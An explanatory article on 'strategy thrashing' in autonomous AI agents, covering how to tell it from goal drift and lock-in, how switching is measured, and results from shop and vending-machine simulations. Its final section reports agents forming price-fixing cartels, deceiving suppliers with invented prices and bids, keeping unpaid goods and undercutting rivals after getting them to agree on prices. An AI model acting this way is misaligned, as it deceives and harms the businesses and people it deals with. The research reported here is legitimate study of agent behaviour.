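# Why autonomous agents switch erratically between strategies under pressure to meet a goal

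## What strategy thrashing is

Strategy thrashing is a pattern of failure in which an autonomous AI system keeps switching between incompatible ways of pursuing its goal before the results could show which works better. Suppose the owner of a small online shop leaves an AI system in charge and asks it to make a profit. On Monday it cuts every price and advertises a sale. Tuesday's takings are unremarkable, so on Wednesday it raises prices above their original level and rewrites the product pages to present the goods as premium. Thursday is quiet, and on Friday it brings back the discounts. The system gives sensible reasons for each decision, and an owner who read only one of them might well approve it. But by the weekend the system has reversed the shop's pricing twice and has only a couple of days of sales under each policy.

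An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out many actions towards a goal. A strategy is a rule or plan meant to guide many later actions. For example, "price low and sell volume" is a strategy, while cutting a dollar off one brand of soap is an action that could fit several strategies. An agent can therefore change its actions every day without changing its strategy, as a shop does when it reprices each morning to match a rival. Commitment means keeping a strategy for a set time or until a stated condition holds, such as "two weeks, or until cash falls below $500".

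The evaluation window is the stretch of results an agent looks at before judging a strategy. In the shop above, it is about two days. Whether that is long enough depends partly on how quickly consequences arrive. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running an online store, where each new order uses cash immediately but refunds and bad reviews arrive later. An agent that judges a product there after two days sees its sales but almost none of its returns.

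Strategy thrashing is repeated switching between incompatible strategies before there is enough evidence to tell which is better. The word comes from computing. Denning (1968) used it in *Thrashing* to describe computers whose performance collapses because they spend their time swapping pages of memory in and out instead of running programs. In his analysis, adding one more program when memory was full could cause the whole service to collapse.

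### Telling thrashing from a justified change of course

Changing strategy is often right, because suppliers fail, seasons change, and first guesses are frequently bad. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), a study of language models playing repeated two-player games, likewise allows that an agent may reasonably change its move when its partner has changed. A count of switches therefore cannot identify thrashing by itself, but three tests can help.

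One test is whether the strategies undo each other's effects. Customers learn from a sale to wait for low prices, but a premium relaunch depends on them accepting high ones, so alternating between the two makes each harder. A shop that improves its photographs in March and its delivery times in April also changes direction, but the April work doesn't undo the March work. In software, an agent undoes its own work if it moves a program to a new database and then back again, but not if it fixes a bug and then writes a test.

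Another test is whether the agent switched before the evidence could tell the strategies apart. An agent that switches too early may still land on the better strategy by luck, so a good outcome doesn't rule out thrashing. Some evidence is decisive immediately, and then the agent doesn't need to wait. A shop that finds it has been selling an item for less than it paid can stop the same afternoon. Daily takings take longer to interpret, because they go up and down for reasons unrelated to the pricing policy.

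The remaining test is whether an agent returns to a dropped option without a new reason. Going back can be sensible when there is a reason, as the human participants in *MerchantBench* showed. These three people, who had never run an online shop, tried more expensive products as their cash grew, then went back to cheaper, faster-selling goods when some of those trials underperformed. The failed trials gave them information they had lacked when they moved away from the cheaper goods. The imaginary shop had no comparable reason to return to discounts on Friday, because all that had happened in between was two days of premium pricing, one of them quiet. This is also the easiest test to apply from an agent's records, because an auditor only has to look for a fact that was missing when the agent dropped the option.

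Each test has exceptions, so the diagnosis is safe only when all three agree. For example, a retailer may alternate high and low prices weekly for two months to compare them. The two prices work against each other, and the retailer keeps returning to a price it has just abandoned. This is still a single strategy, because the retailer is running an experiment with an evaluation window fixed in advance, whereas the thrashing shop has no such plan for deciding.

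Real cases are seldom as clear as the imaginary shop. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent was offering Anthropic employees a 25% discount when one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. It called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its pricing and eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The two policies cancel each other, and Anthropic mentions no new information about profits that could have justified the return. But customers were putting pressure on the agent by repeatedly asking for discounts over the office chat system, and Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to give in.

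The case fits less well on timing. Nearly every customer was eligible for the discount, so simple arithmetic gave the agent enough evidence to drop it. The mistake was bringing it back. A single reversal is also weak support for the word "repeated". The episode is best read as one cycle of the pattern in a real shop, with a cause that had little to do with noisy sales figures.

### A shop with two strategies

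How much evidence is enough depends on the numbers. In an invented example, a shop agent can follow one of two strategies. Strategy A, pricing low to sell more, earns $100 a day on average. Strategy B, pricing high to earn more on each sale, averages $90 a day. Daily earnings under either strategy have a standard deviation of $30, a measure of how widely they scatter around the average. Every switch, in either direction, costs $15 in repricing work and customers put off by the change.

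The agent does not know the two averages and sees only what the shop earned each day under the strategy it was using. The example also simplifies real life by keeping the averages fixed, making each day's luck independent of the last, and having earnings arrive the same evening. In *MerchantBench*, by contrast, demand for each product follows a year of real sales histories, so a good product can become a bad one during the year. The example keeps the market constant so that market changes cannot explain why an agent keeps switching.

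### Failures that look similar

Strategy thrashing differs from goal drift, which is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agents were told to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. They then saw news of rivals doing well and emails from stakeholders urging the fund to care more about profit, though no message directly ordered a change of goal. An agent that began buying profitable, high-emission stocks had drifted. A thrashing agent would still be trying to cut emissions but would keep switching between ways of doing so.

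All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some degree. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the trading simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But several of those models did drift when they took over from a weaker agent and inherited its record of drifting decisions.

Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish goal consistency, where decisions keep serving the long-term objective, from "evidence-calibrated adaptation", which is how an agent keeps or revises its policy as feedback builds up. Thrashing is a failure of adaptation. For example, an agent can pursue profit every day for a year but never keep a pricing policy for more than three days.

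Looping is repetition without progress. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines it mechanically as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. One of the models tested did this in 12.4% of its samples. That check would miss a thrashing agent, because its consecutive decisions differ. In the shop, the Monday, Wednesday and Friday decisions never repeat back to back, so the cycle is visible only across the whole week.

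Strategy thrashing within a run can also be confused with differences between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. The agent is unreliable, which matters to the customer, but each run may have been steady from start to finish. Conversely, five copies of a shop agent could all discount on Monday, go premium on Wednesday and discount again on Friday, and they would score as highly consistent in a comparison between runs. Lorè and colleagues point out that averages can also hide switching, because if half of a population of agents chooses each option in every round, the total looks stable even when every agent is alternating.

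Lock-in is the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps a poor strategy despite available evidence against it. One agent can show both failures. The *Project Vend* shopkeeper that kept returning to discounts also continued to sell Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out.

### Whether thrashing is a failure of its own

Researchers have not settled whether thrashing is a distinct failure or a symptom of another problem, such as poor evidence, poor memory or a badly set goal. The answer affects how to repair an agent. If the shop agent brings back discounts because its notes never recorded why it dropped them, better notes will fix the problem, but if it would do the same with perfect notes, the repair has to target the switching itself.

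Several findings support the view that thrashing is a symptom. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) attribute what they call strategic drift to limited attention. They argue that over thousands of steps a model loses track of its earlier subgoals, so its local decisions no longer form a coherent plan. When they gave agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II a bank of successful past games and a working memory for recent changes, the agents won more often. The higher win rate is only indirect evidence that the agents switched strategies less.

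*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models held useful information but did not maintain it stably or act on it reliably. Its experiments used probes, which are simple tools for reading information out of a model's internal activity. The probes recovered facts such as an opponent's strategy better than the model's own statements did. On this account, an erratic agent may form a correct belief and later lose it.

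Existing catalogues of agent failures weakly support this. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten types, none of which is switching between strategies. The closest are "Step Loop", the unjustified repetition of earlier steps, and "Context Miss", which covers overlooking relevant information from the agent's history. The shop's return to discounts could count as either. But Bi and colleagues built their own test set from web browsing and software repair tasks, which have a definite end and seldom involve a standing policy like a pricing strategy. A catalogue drawn from long-running businesses might contain different types.

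The case for treating strategy thrashing as a separate failure is that some agents switch even when they have enough evidence and memory. Lorè and colleagues tested models on several games, including Harmony, in which one action earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The prompt listed the payoffs and the record of play, which never ran beyond ten rounds. Yet when two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played Harmony without exchanging messages, both changed their action every round in 591 of 600 games. Noisy evidence can't explain this, and forgetting probably doesn't. Letting each player send one non-binding sentence before moving cut switching by about 70% across all the games and models, although the payoffs and the goal stayed the same.

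Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found something similar in a game where several players submit numbers that must add up to a hidden target. Telling the group exactly how far off it was helped human players a great deal and language models very little. The models kept changing their numbers far more than people did, even though they could see all the previous rounds. Training that rewarded a model for keeping its number, when it could give a coherent reason, reduced the excessive switching.

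These results show that agents can tend to switch even when they have all the information they need. It is less certain how far the results apply to running a shop. The models in the two-player games were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and those in the number game date from 2024 and 2025. Changing a number or a move is also a much smaller step than changing a business strategy. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing agents in a simulated supermarket. The agents often revised their strategies from one day to the next even when conditions were fairly stable, and the paper counts this instability as a separate cause of failure. However, most of the changes were to detailed operating plans, such as which products to focus on and which supplier to use, while the broad strategies were more stable. Measuring how much a plan changed also doesn't show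 whether the change was a mistake.

Isolating the cause of the switching would require an experiment that improves an agent's evidence, memory and goal one at a time and counts the switches after each change. In practice, developers have mostly changed several things at once. For the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper agent software for tracking customers, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its manager. The shop did better, and the number of discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived. However, refunds tripled over the same period, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks and doubts that the manager helped at all. Because Anthropic made so many changes together,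 it is unclear whether the shopkeeper had needed a better memory or just a rule that stopped it from reconsidering its decisions.

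## How switching is measured within a single run

To find out whether a better memory would steady an agent, an experimenter has to measure how often it switches, and the result depends on what counts as a decision point. The switch rate is the share of adjacent pairs of decision points between which the agent changed its choice. The imaginary shop discounted on Monday and Tuesday, charged premium prices on Wednesday and Thursday, and went back to discounts on Friday. If every day is a decision point, the agent changed its choice in two of the four pairs, a rate of 50%. If only the three days on which it announced a policy are decision points, it changed its choice in both pairs, a rate of 100%.

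The experimenter must also decide when two choices count as different. That is obvious in a game with two moves, but a business strategy may be a page of prose whose wording changes every day. Researchers have tried comparing the written strategies, counting moves in simple games, and tracking which software tools an agent calls.

### Comparing written strategies

In the first version of RetailBench (Zhang et al., March 2026), the agent began each simulated day by reviewing its current strategy, checking the supermarket's data and setting a strategy for the day, which it could not edit again until the next morning. One part, the macro strategy, held broad guidelines such as "Focus on high-margin products". Another part, the execution strategy, was a form whose fields included the products that needed attention, the supplier of each product, the items to reorder and the prices to adjust.

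For the macro strategies, a language model compared each day's text with the previous day's and returned a similarity score from 0 to 1, without giving reasons. The prompt defined 1.0 as identical or almost identical, 0.6 to 0.7 as somewhat similar with some common points, and 0.0 to 0.1 as completely different.

Zhang and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare execution strategies. The index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A sample plan in the paper lists three products for attention, including a brand of tissues and a soup. If the next morning's list kept those two but replaced the third with a soft drink, two products would appear in both lists and four in at least one, so the index would be 2/4, or 0.5. The paper applies the index to four fields of the form. One of them, the list of news stories to watch, stays empty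 in the benchmark's Easy setting, which has no news.

Both procedures give one similarity figure for each pair of neighbouring days, and the paper's instability scores measure how much similarity changes over the run. One score is the standard deviation of the day-to-day changes in similarity. Another is total variation, which adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. If similarity goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, the changes are −0.4 and +0.3, and the total variation is 0.7.

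In the Easy setting, which has only five product categories, the standard deviation ranged from 0.069 to 0.240 across models for broad strategy and from 0.204 to 0.391 for execution. The paper's finding that agents changed their detailed plans more than their broad ones rests on these figures. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two are measured differently. Replacing one product in a list of three cuts the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.5, while a model comparing two sets of guidelines might well score an equally small edit at 0.8 or 0.9.

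A more serious problem is that the instability scores can't distinguish an agent that replaces its entire strategy every day from one that never changes anything. Similarity already compares two days, and the scores measure changes in similarity. The first agent's similarity would stay at 0 and the second's would also stay constant, so both would have an instability of zero. The similarity figures do separate the two agents, and Zhang and colleagues plot them over time, so a reader needs those plots as well as the scores.

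Total variation also grows with the length of a run, because each extra day adds another change to the sum. Kimi K2 had the highest total variation in the Easy setting, but its runs lasted 54 days on average, compared with 37.5 for Qwen-235B. An agent that kept its shop open for the full 180 days could easily score worse than one that went bankrupt in the second month. Dividing total variation by the number of days would fix this.

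Neither procedure separates good changes from bad ones, and the paper's sample strategy shows how hard that would be from the text alone. Its macro strategy is a status report. Tissues are about to run out, with deliveries due on 8 and 10 October, and soup sales have fallen since a price rise. Once the tissues arrive, the next report should read differently, even if the agent still has the same idea of how to run the shop. Tissues can also drop off the list of products needing attention, which lowers the Jaccard index even though the change is no cause for concern. But if the agent cut the price of soup one day and raised it the next, soup would be on the list both days, and the list would show no change.

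The rating model can make mistakes too. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a language model marked the steps at which an agent proposed an action and then abandoned it. An independent review confirmed 40 of 60 labels. In most of the errors, the model had mistaken a choice of where to begin a search for a change of mind. Rating the similarity of two strategies is a different task, so the error rate may differ, but any inconsistency in the ratings adds directly to the measured instability.

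Some researchers ask the judge for a category instead of a number. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning problems, uses the labels "refine" (improving the same core approach), "abandon" (moving to a different kind of approach) and "regress". To detect regression, the judge also receives the plan before the current one. This extra plan matters for diagnosing thrashing because comparing the imaginary shop's Friday only with its Thursday would show that something changed, but not that the agent had gone back to Tuesday's discounts.

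Another option is to compare the agent's behaviour with its instructions. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage investment portfolios, gives each round a consistency score between 0 and 1. The score is an unweighted average of four components: how little the agent's investment style has drifted, how consistent its trading volume is, how closely it follows its signals, and how well it matches its mandate. A score below 0.7 triggers a warning and halves the largest change the agent may make to any holding. This approach avoids treating every daily adjustment as instability, but it might miss an agent that switches erratically between two strategies that both fit a loosely worded mandate.

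The revised version of RetailBench uses different diagnostics for long-term consistency. One is the share of products the agent acted on that receive another action within seven days. A hand-written policy with inside information about the simulator followed up on 99% of such products, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 73% and GPT-5.5 on 44%. This measure detects neglect, which is a real failing, but not erratic switching, because an agent that raised and lowered the price of the same product every day would have a perfect follow-up rate.

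### Counting moves in repeated games

In a game with two moves, researchers can count switches without interpreting prose. Lorè and colleagues (September 2026) had pairs of language models play ten rounds, choosing A or B each time, so every player had nine chances to switch. A player's switching rate is the number of changes divided by nine. A player who chose A twice, then B three times, then A for the remaining five rounds switched twice, a rate of 22%.

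The study tested every combination of four models, four games and six descriptions of the situation, such as rival firms or close friends. Each combination was run with 100 pairs who could send messages and 100 who could not, for a total of 19,200 pairs. The average switch rate was 63.8% without messages and 18.9% when both players sent a non-binding sentence before every move.

The 63.8% switch rate is surprising because it is higher than random choice would produce. Suppose an agent picks A with probability p in every round, regardless of what happened before, and otherwise picks B. It switches if it picks A and then B, which has probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, which has the same probability. Its expected switch rate is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 50% when p is one half. An agent that picked A 70% of the time would switch at 42% of its opportunities.

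A single short run often has a switching rate above one half by chance, but very rarely a rate of 100%. A player choosing each move by a fair coin flip would switch at all nine opportunities in an average of one run in 512. Without messages, 91.5% of the players using Qwen 2.5 7B switched every time, as did 83.2% of those using Granite 3.3 8B. In these models, each move depended on the one before it and usually reversed it, rather than being chosen at random.

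Two of the games show how much the models differed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both score more if they both choose A than if they both choose B. In Harmony, A is always the better move.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's Dilemma, messages | Harmony, no messages | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 99.8% | 9.3% |
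| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 11.0% |

Most of the fall in the overall average therefore comes from Qwen and Granite, which had the most room to improve. After correction for the number of tests, messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. They increased it in five, all of which described the players as friends or colleagues.

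The Harmony results are the best evidence that the switching was a mistake. A player who chooses A earns 5 points if the partner also chooses A and 3 if the partner chooses B, while choosing B earns only 1 or 0. Nearly three quarters of the perfectly alternating Qwen pairs moved in step, both choosing A and then both choosing B, which averages 2.5 points a round when 5 were available. These players weren't copying each other's last move, because two copiers who started on the same move would have stayed on it for the whole game.

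Lorè and colleagues raise the possibility that the models switch not for strategic reasons but because they tend not to repeat their last answer. The study did not test this, which would require changing how the prompt presents the earlier rounds. If so, the switch rate in these games mostly reflects a tendency in text generation, and it's unclear whether that tendency would affect an agent that writes a paragraph of reasoning before it sets a price.

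A high switch rate can come from an agent that is undecided, or from one that is sure of itself every time but keeps changing its mind. Lorè and colleagues separate these by looking at the probability the model gives to A, written p₁ in one round and p₂ in the next. If the agent drew its two moves independently from those probabilities, the chance that they would differ is:

(p₂ − p₁)² + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

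The squared term measures probability drift, the change in the agent's preference between rounds. The other two terms measure action uncertainty, which is highest when the agent is split evenly between A and B. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.5 in both rounds has no drift and an expected switch rate of 0.5, all of it from uncertainty. An agent that goes from 0.9 to 0.1 has an expected switch rate of 0.82, with 0.64 from drift and 0.18 from uncertainty. Averaging several answers as a repair would help the undecided agent but not the confident one, which would give the same wrong answer each time.

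To estimate how much uncertainty and drift each contributed to expected switching, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Lower uncertainty accounted for 8.7 points and reduced drift for 4.2. Irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green", lowered expected switching by 7.4 points, almost entirely by reducing uncertainty. When the prompt presented the same sentences as a message from the partner, expected switching rose by 8.2 points. So some of the reduction came from having any extra text, but the content mattered when the prompt presented the text as the partner's message.

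In another experiment, Lorè and colleagues looked for the cause of switching inside two models, Qwen and Falcon. They recorded each model's internal activity after messages promising mutual benefit and after messages putting the sender's own score first. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. The researchers then had the models play new games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, and removed the component of activity along that direction whenever a model chose its move. Doing this at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen remained confident about each move as it alternated, so the switching did not come from indecision.

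This shows that steady play depended on something in the late layers, but not necessarily on this particular direction. The study never removed a random direction for comparison, and removing any direction from that layer might have had a similar effect. The two kinds of message also favoured different moves, so the direction may represent a preference for A or B as much as anything about cooperation.

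The switch rate doesn't measure whether an agent's moves are good or predictable. An agent that chose the worse move in every round would score 0%, while one that alternated every round would score 100% even though its next move would be easy to predict. To identify regular alternation, Lorè and colleagues also count how often a move differs from the last one but matches the one before that. The median player using Qwen or Granite without messages had the highest possible score on this measure in every game.

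What happened just before each switch also matters. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) accounts for this in pairs of agents that repeatedly negotiate how to allocate resources. The agents changed their allocation after 84.3% of the rounds that fell short of the best result, which is often sensible. But they kept the same allocation after only 51.5% of the rounds that had not overdrawn the resources. A shop could likewise compare how often its agent changes policy after good days and after bad ones.

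It is unclear how far the game results extend to current agents, because the study used only small models, none trained specifically for reasoning. Ten rounds are also too few to show whether the cycle would have lasted or died out. The near-perfect alternation is a solid finding about two small models in short games, and the counting method would work equally well for larger models and longer games.

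### Measuring disorder in tool calls

Agents that edit software or do research on the web have no fixed set of moves to count, but they leave a log of their tool calls. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) use that log to detect "meltdown", a transition from coherent, even if mistaken, work to incoherent behaviour such as repeating the same calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing a tool's output.

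Their detector calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls, a measure of how evenly the agent spread those calls over different tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Five calls to one tool give an entropy of 0 bits, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32 bits. The detector reports a meltdown when the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier.

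Suppose an agent fixing a program runs the tests, reads a file, searches the web for the error message, reads another file and writes a correction. Reading makes up 0.4 of the calls and the other three tools make up 0.2 each, so the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.92 bits. If the previous five calls were three reads and two writes, their entropy was 0.97 bits, so the detector would report a meltdown even though this is a reasonable way to fix a bug.

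The threshold makes such false alarms likely. Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, which is below the threshold, so the detector responds only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. Khanal and colleagues intended the comparison with earlier calls to separate sudden jumps from ordinary exploration, but calibration set the minimum jump to zero, so any increase is enough.

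Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, making 23,392 attempts in total. The longest tasks would take a person two hours or more. On these, using a standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and decision loop), the detector flagged meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's attempts and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. These were also two of the most successful models. The six models that were weakest on long tasks had a meltdown rate of 0% on them.

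The paper calls this a paradox and attributes it to ambition. It argues that strong models attempt complicated strategies that sometimes get out of control, while weak models follow shallow routines that stay orderly but never finish the job. When a meltdown is detected, it recommends saving the agent's progress and restarting the agent with a fresh context instead of abandoning the task.

A simpler explanation is that competent agents use more tools. An agent that only reads and writes files can never cross the threshold, however confused it is. The ambition explanation also doesn't fit the other strong models very well. Kimi K2.5 completed about 80% of the longest tasks, the same share as DeepSeek V3, but had a meltdown rate of only 4%. Ambition could still play a part, but different working habits would produce the same numbers.

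Part of the paper's account also conflicts with its own formula. Its example of a strategy going wrong includes an agent repeatedly calling the same tool with slightly different inputs. Those calls would lower the entropy and make a detection less likely. A separate safeguard in the test software stopped agents that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, but it would miss calls with small variations.

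Comparing the detector's reports with human judgements would settle much of this. Khanal and colleagues describe a procedure for setting the threshold from 50 hand-labelled attempts, but they set it automatically from 1,590 attempts at short tasks and left the comparison with human labels and actual failures to later work. Until someone makes that comparison, the 19% is best read as a rate of unusually varied tool use.

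Varied tool use is weak evidence about strategy, because an agent may need four tools to carry out one plan. Conversely, the thrashing shop can switch from discounts to premium prices and back using only the tool that sets prices, so its tool-use entropy would stay at zero.

Measuring repetition requires a different formula, called loop rate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the number of different actions or states divided by the number of steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts the same definition. An agent that alternates between two actions for ten steps has a loop rate of 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. However, an agent that sensibly sticks to one action for ten steps scores even higher, at 0.9.

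The table below applies the formulas to the same invented behaviour to show how they differ. A shop agent makes one pricing decision a day for ten days, always with the same tool. Similarity between neighbouring days is 1 if the policy stays the same and 0 if it changes.

| Pricing over ten days | Switch rate | Total variation in similarity | Loop rate | Tool-call entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts every day | 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
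| Five days of discounts, then five of premium prices | 11% | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Discounts and premium prices on alternate days | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the switch rate puts the three agents in the expected order. Total variation makes the agent that changed once look the least stable and gives daily alternation the same score as never changing. Loop rate doesn't distinguish a single change from nine. The switch rate is therefore the best starting point for a shop with a few clearly defined policies, provided the decision points are fixed in advance. It still can't show whether the single change on day six came too soon, because that depends on the sales figures the agent had by then.

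## What long business and trading simulations show

Calculating how often an agent switches strategies requires a full record of its decisions, but most business benchmarks publish only final balances and a few striking episodes. The episodes still help distinguish erratic switching from other failures. An agent can ruin a shop without changing strategy, for example by misreading an email and overreacting, or by keeping the wrong price for months. Most of the failures researchers have described in detail are of this kind, and clear cases of erratic switching are rare.

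### Misread deliveries in the first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices, and instruct a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which counted unsold goods at their wholesale price.

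Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who played. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Most breakdowns began the same way. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. That morning, it told the second agent to stock the goods, which failed because the delivery came later in the day. The agent only had to check again in the afternoon, but several agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the delivery arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier legal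 threats every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

These agents behaved erratically without thrashing between strategies. Haiku kept the same false theory until its money ran out, which is closer to lock-in. The closest case to an unjustified change of strategy was Sonnet's second-shortest run, in which the agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new site. The real problem was that it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine. Backlund and Petersson don't describe it switching back to its earlier strategy.

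In the most profitable run, Sonnet followed one routine throughout. It checked its balance each day, recorded the results and emailed a supplier when the machine ran low. Backlund and Petersson credit the model with finding the winning strategy and sticking to it. This run alone doesn't establish whether steadiness caused the success, because an agent with good sales has less reason to change anything. The routine was also flawed, because the agent often ordered new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage, even as unused stock piled up.

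Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down because they were losing their early history. Each agent's memory held only the latest 30,000 tokens (fragments of words). If this limit were the cause, sales should have stopped at around the time the memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Nine models are too few to rule out a link, but GPT-4o mini, the one model they tested with different memory sizes, did worse with a larger memory.

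Financial pressure didn't explain much either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100, but a higher fee drains the account faster however good the agent's decisions are. Each setting had only five runs of one fairly weak model, so this is limited evidence about pressure in general.

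### Misconduct and caution in Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, lists new difficulties including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

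GPT-6 Astra came first on the September 2026 Vending-Bench leaderboard, with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 third with $11,182. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, does not collapse as Sonnet did in 2025. Andon Labs reports its average over five runs with a margin of ±$1,074. If one run had ended near zero, that margin would have been at least $3,900, whether it is a standard error or a standard deviation. The remaining gap to $63,000 must therefore come from ordinary business decisions across all the runs.

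Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes poor decisions by a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, a version of the game where several agents run machines at the same location, it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there even after sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning". Opus 4.8 stuck with a clearly failing price rather than switching erratically between prices.

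The same model also rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run, or once every three or four days over a year. These rewrites do not necessarily mean that it kept changing strategy, since many could have been routine updates to stock figures. Andon Labs lists the habit as wasted time but did not compare the versions to see whether the strategy itself changed. Poor memory may have caused the rewriting. At the "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as at "High", so the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. It earned much more at "High", and Andon Labs suspects this was because it could remember things for longer.

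*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a clearer reversal. In one Arena run, Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and passing it off as "market stabilization". It had a new reason to do so, because it and the rival were losing their margins in a war of one-cent price cuts. Andon Labs doesn't report that it went back to refusing, so the episode looks like a serious but one-way failure, in which the agent became willing to consider breaking a rule under commercial pressure. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

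Some misconduct looks erratic only when the agent's promises are compared with its prices. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an Arena game in which the agents were buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as they agreed. Sales of water at Claude Opus 5's machine fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the game's management and demanded a penalty. Each step served Sol's plan to undercut its rivals while they kept their prices up, but a method that compared its stated policy from one day to the next would record a sharp change.

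Later models have cheated just as consistently. Andon Labs found no collusion when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in September, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

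On this evidence, strong models under pressure to make a profit are more likely to show sustained misconduct than erratic switching. This conclusion is tentative because Andon Labs searches its logs for misconduct and does not count changes of strategy. An agent that lied to suppliers all year could also have changed its prices every other day without anyone reporting it. The instructions may also encourage ruthless behaviour by telling the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and some agents reasoned that nobody real would be harmed.

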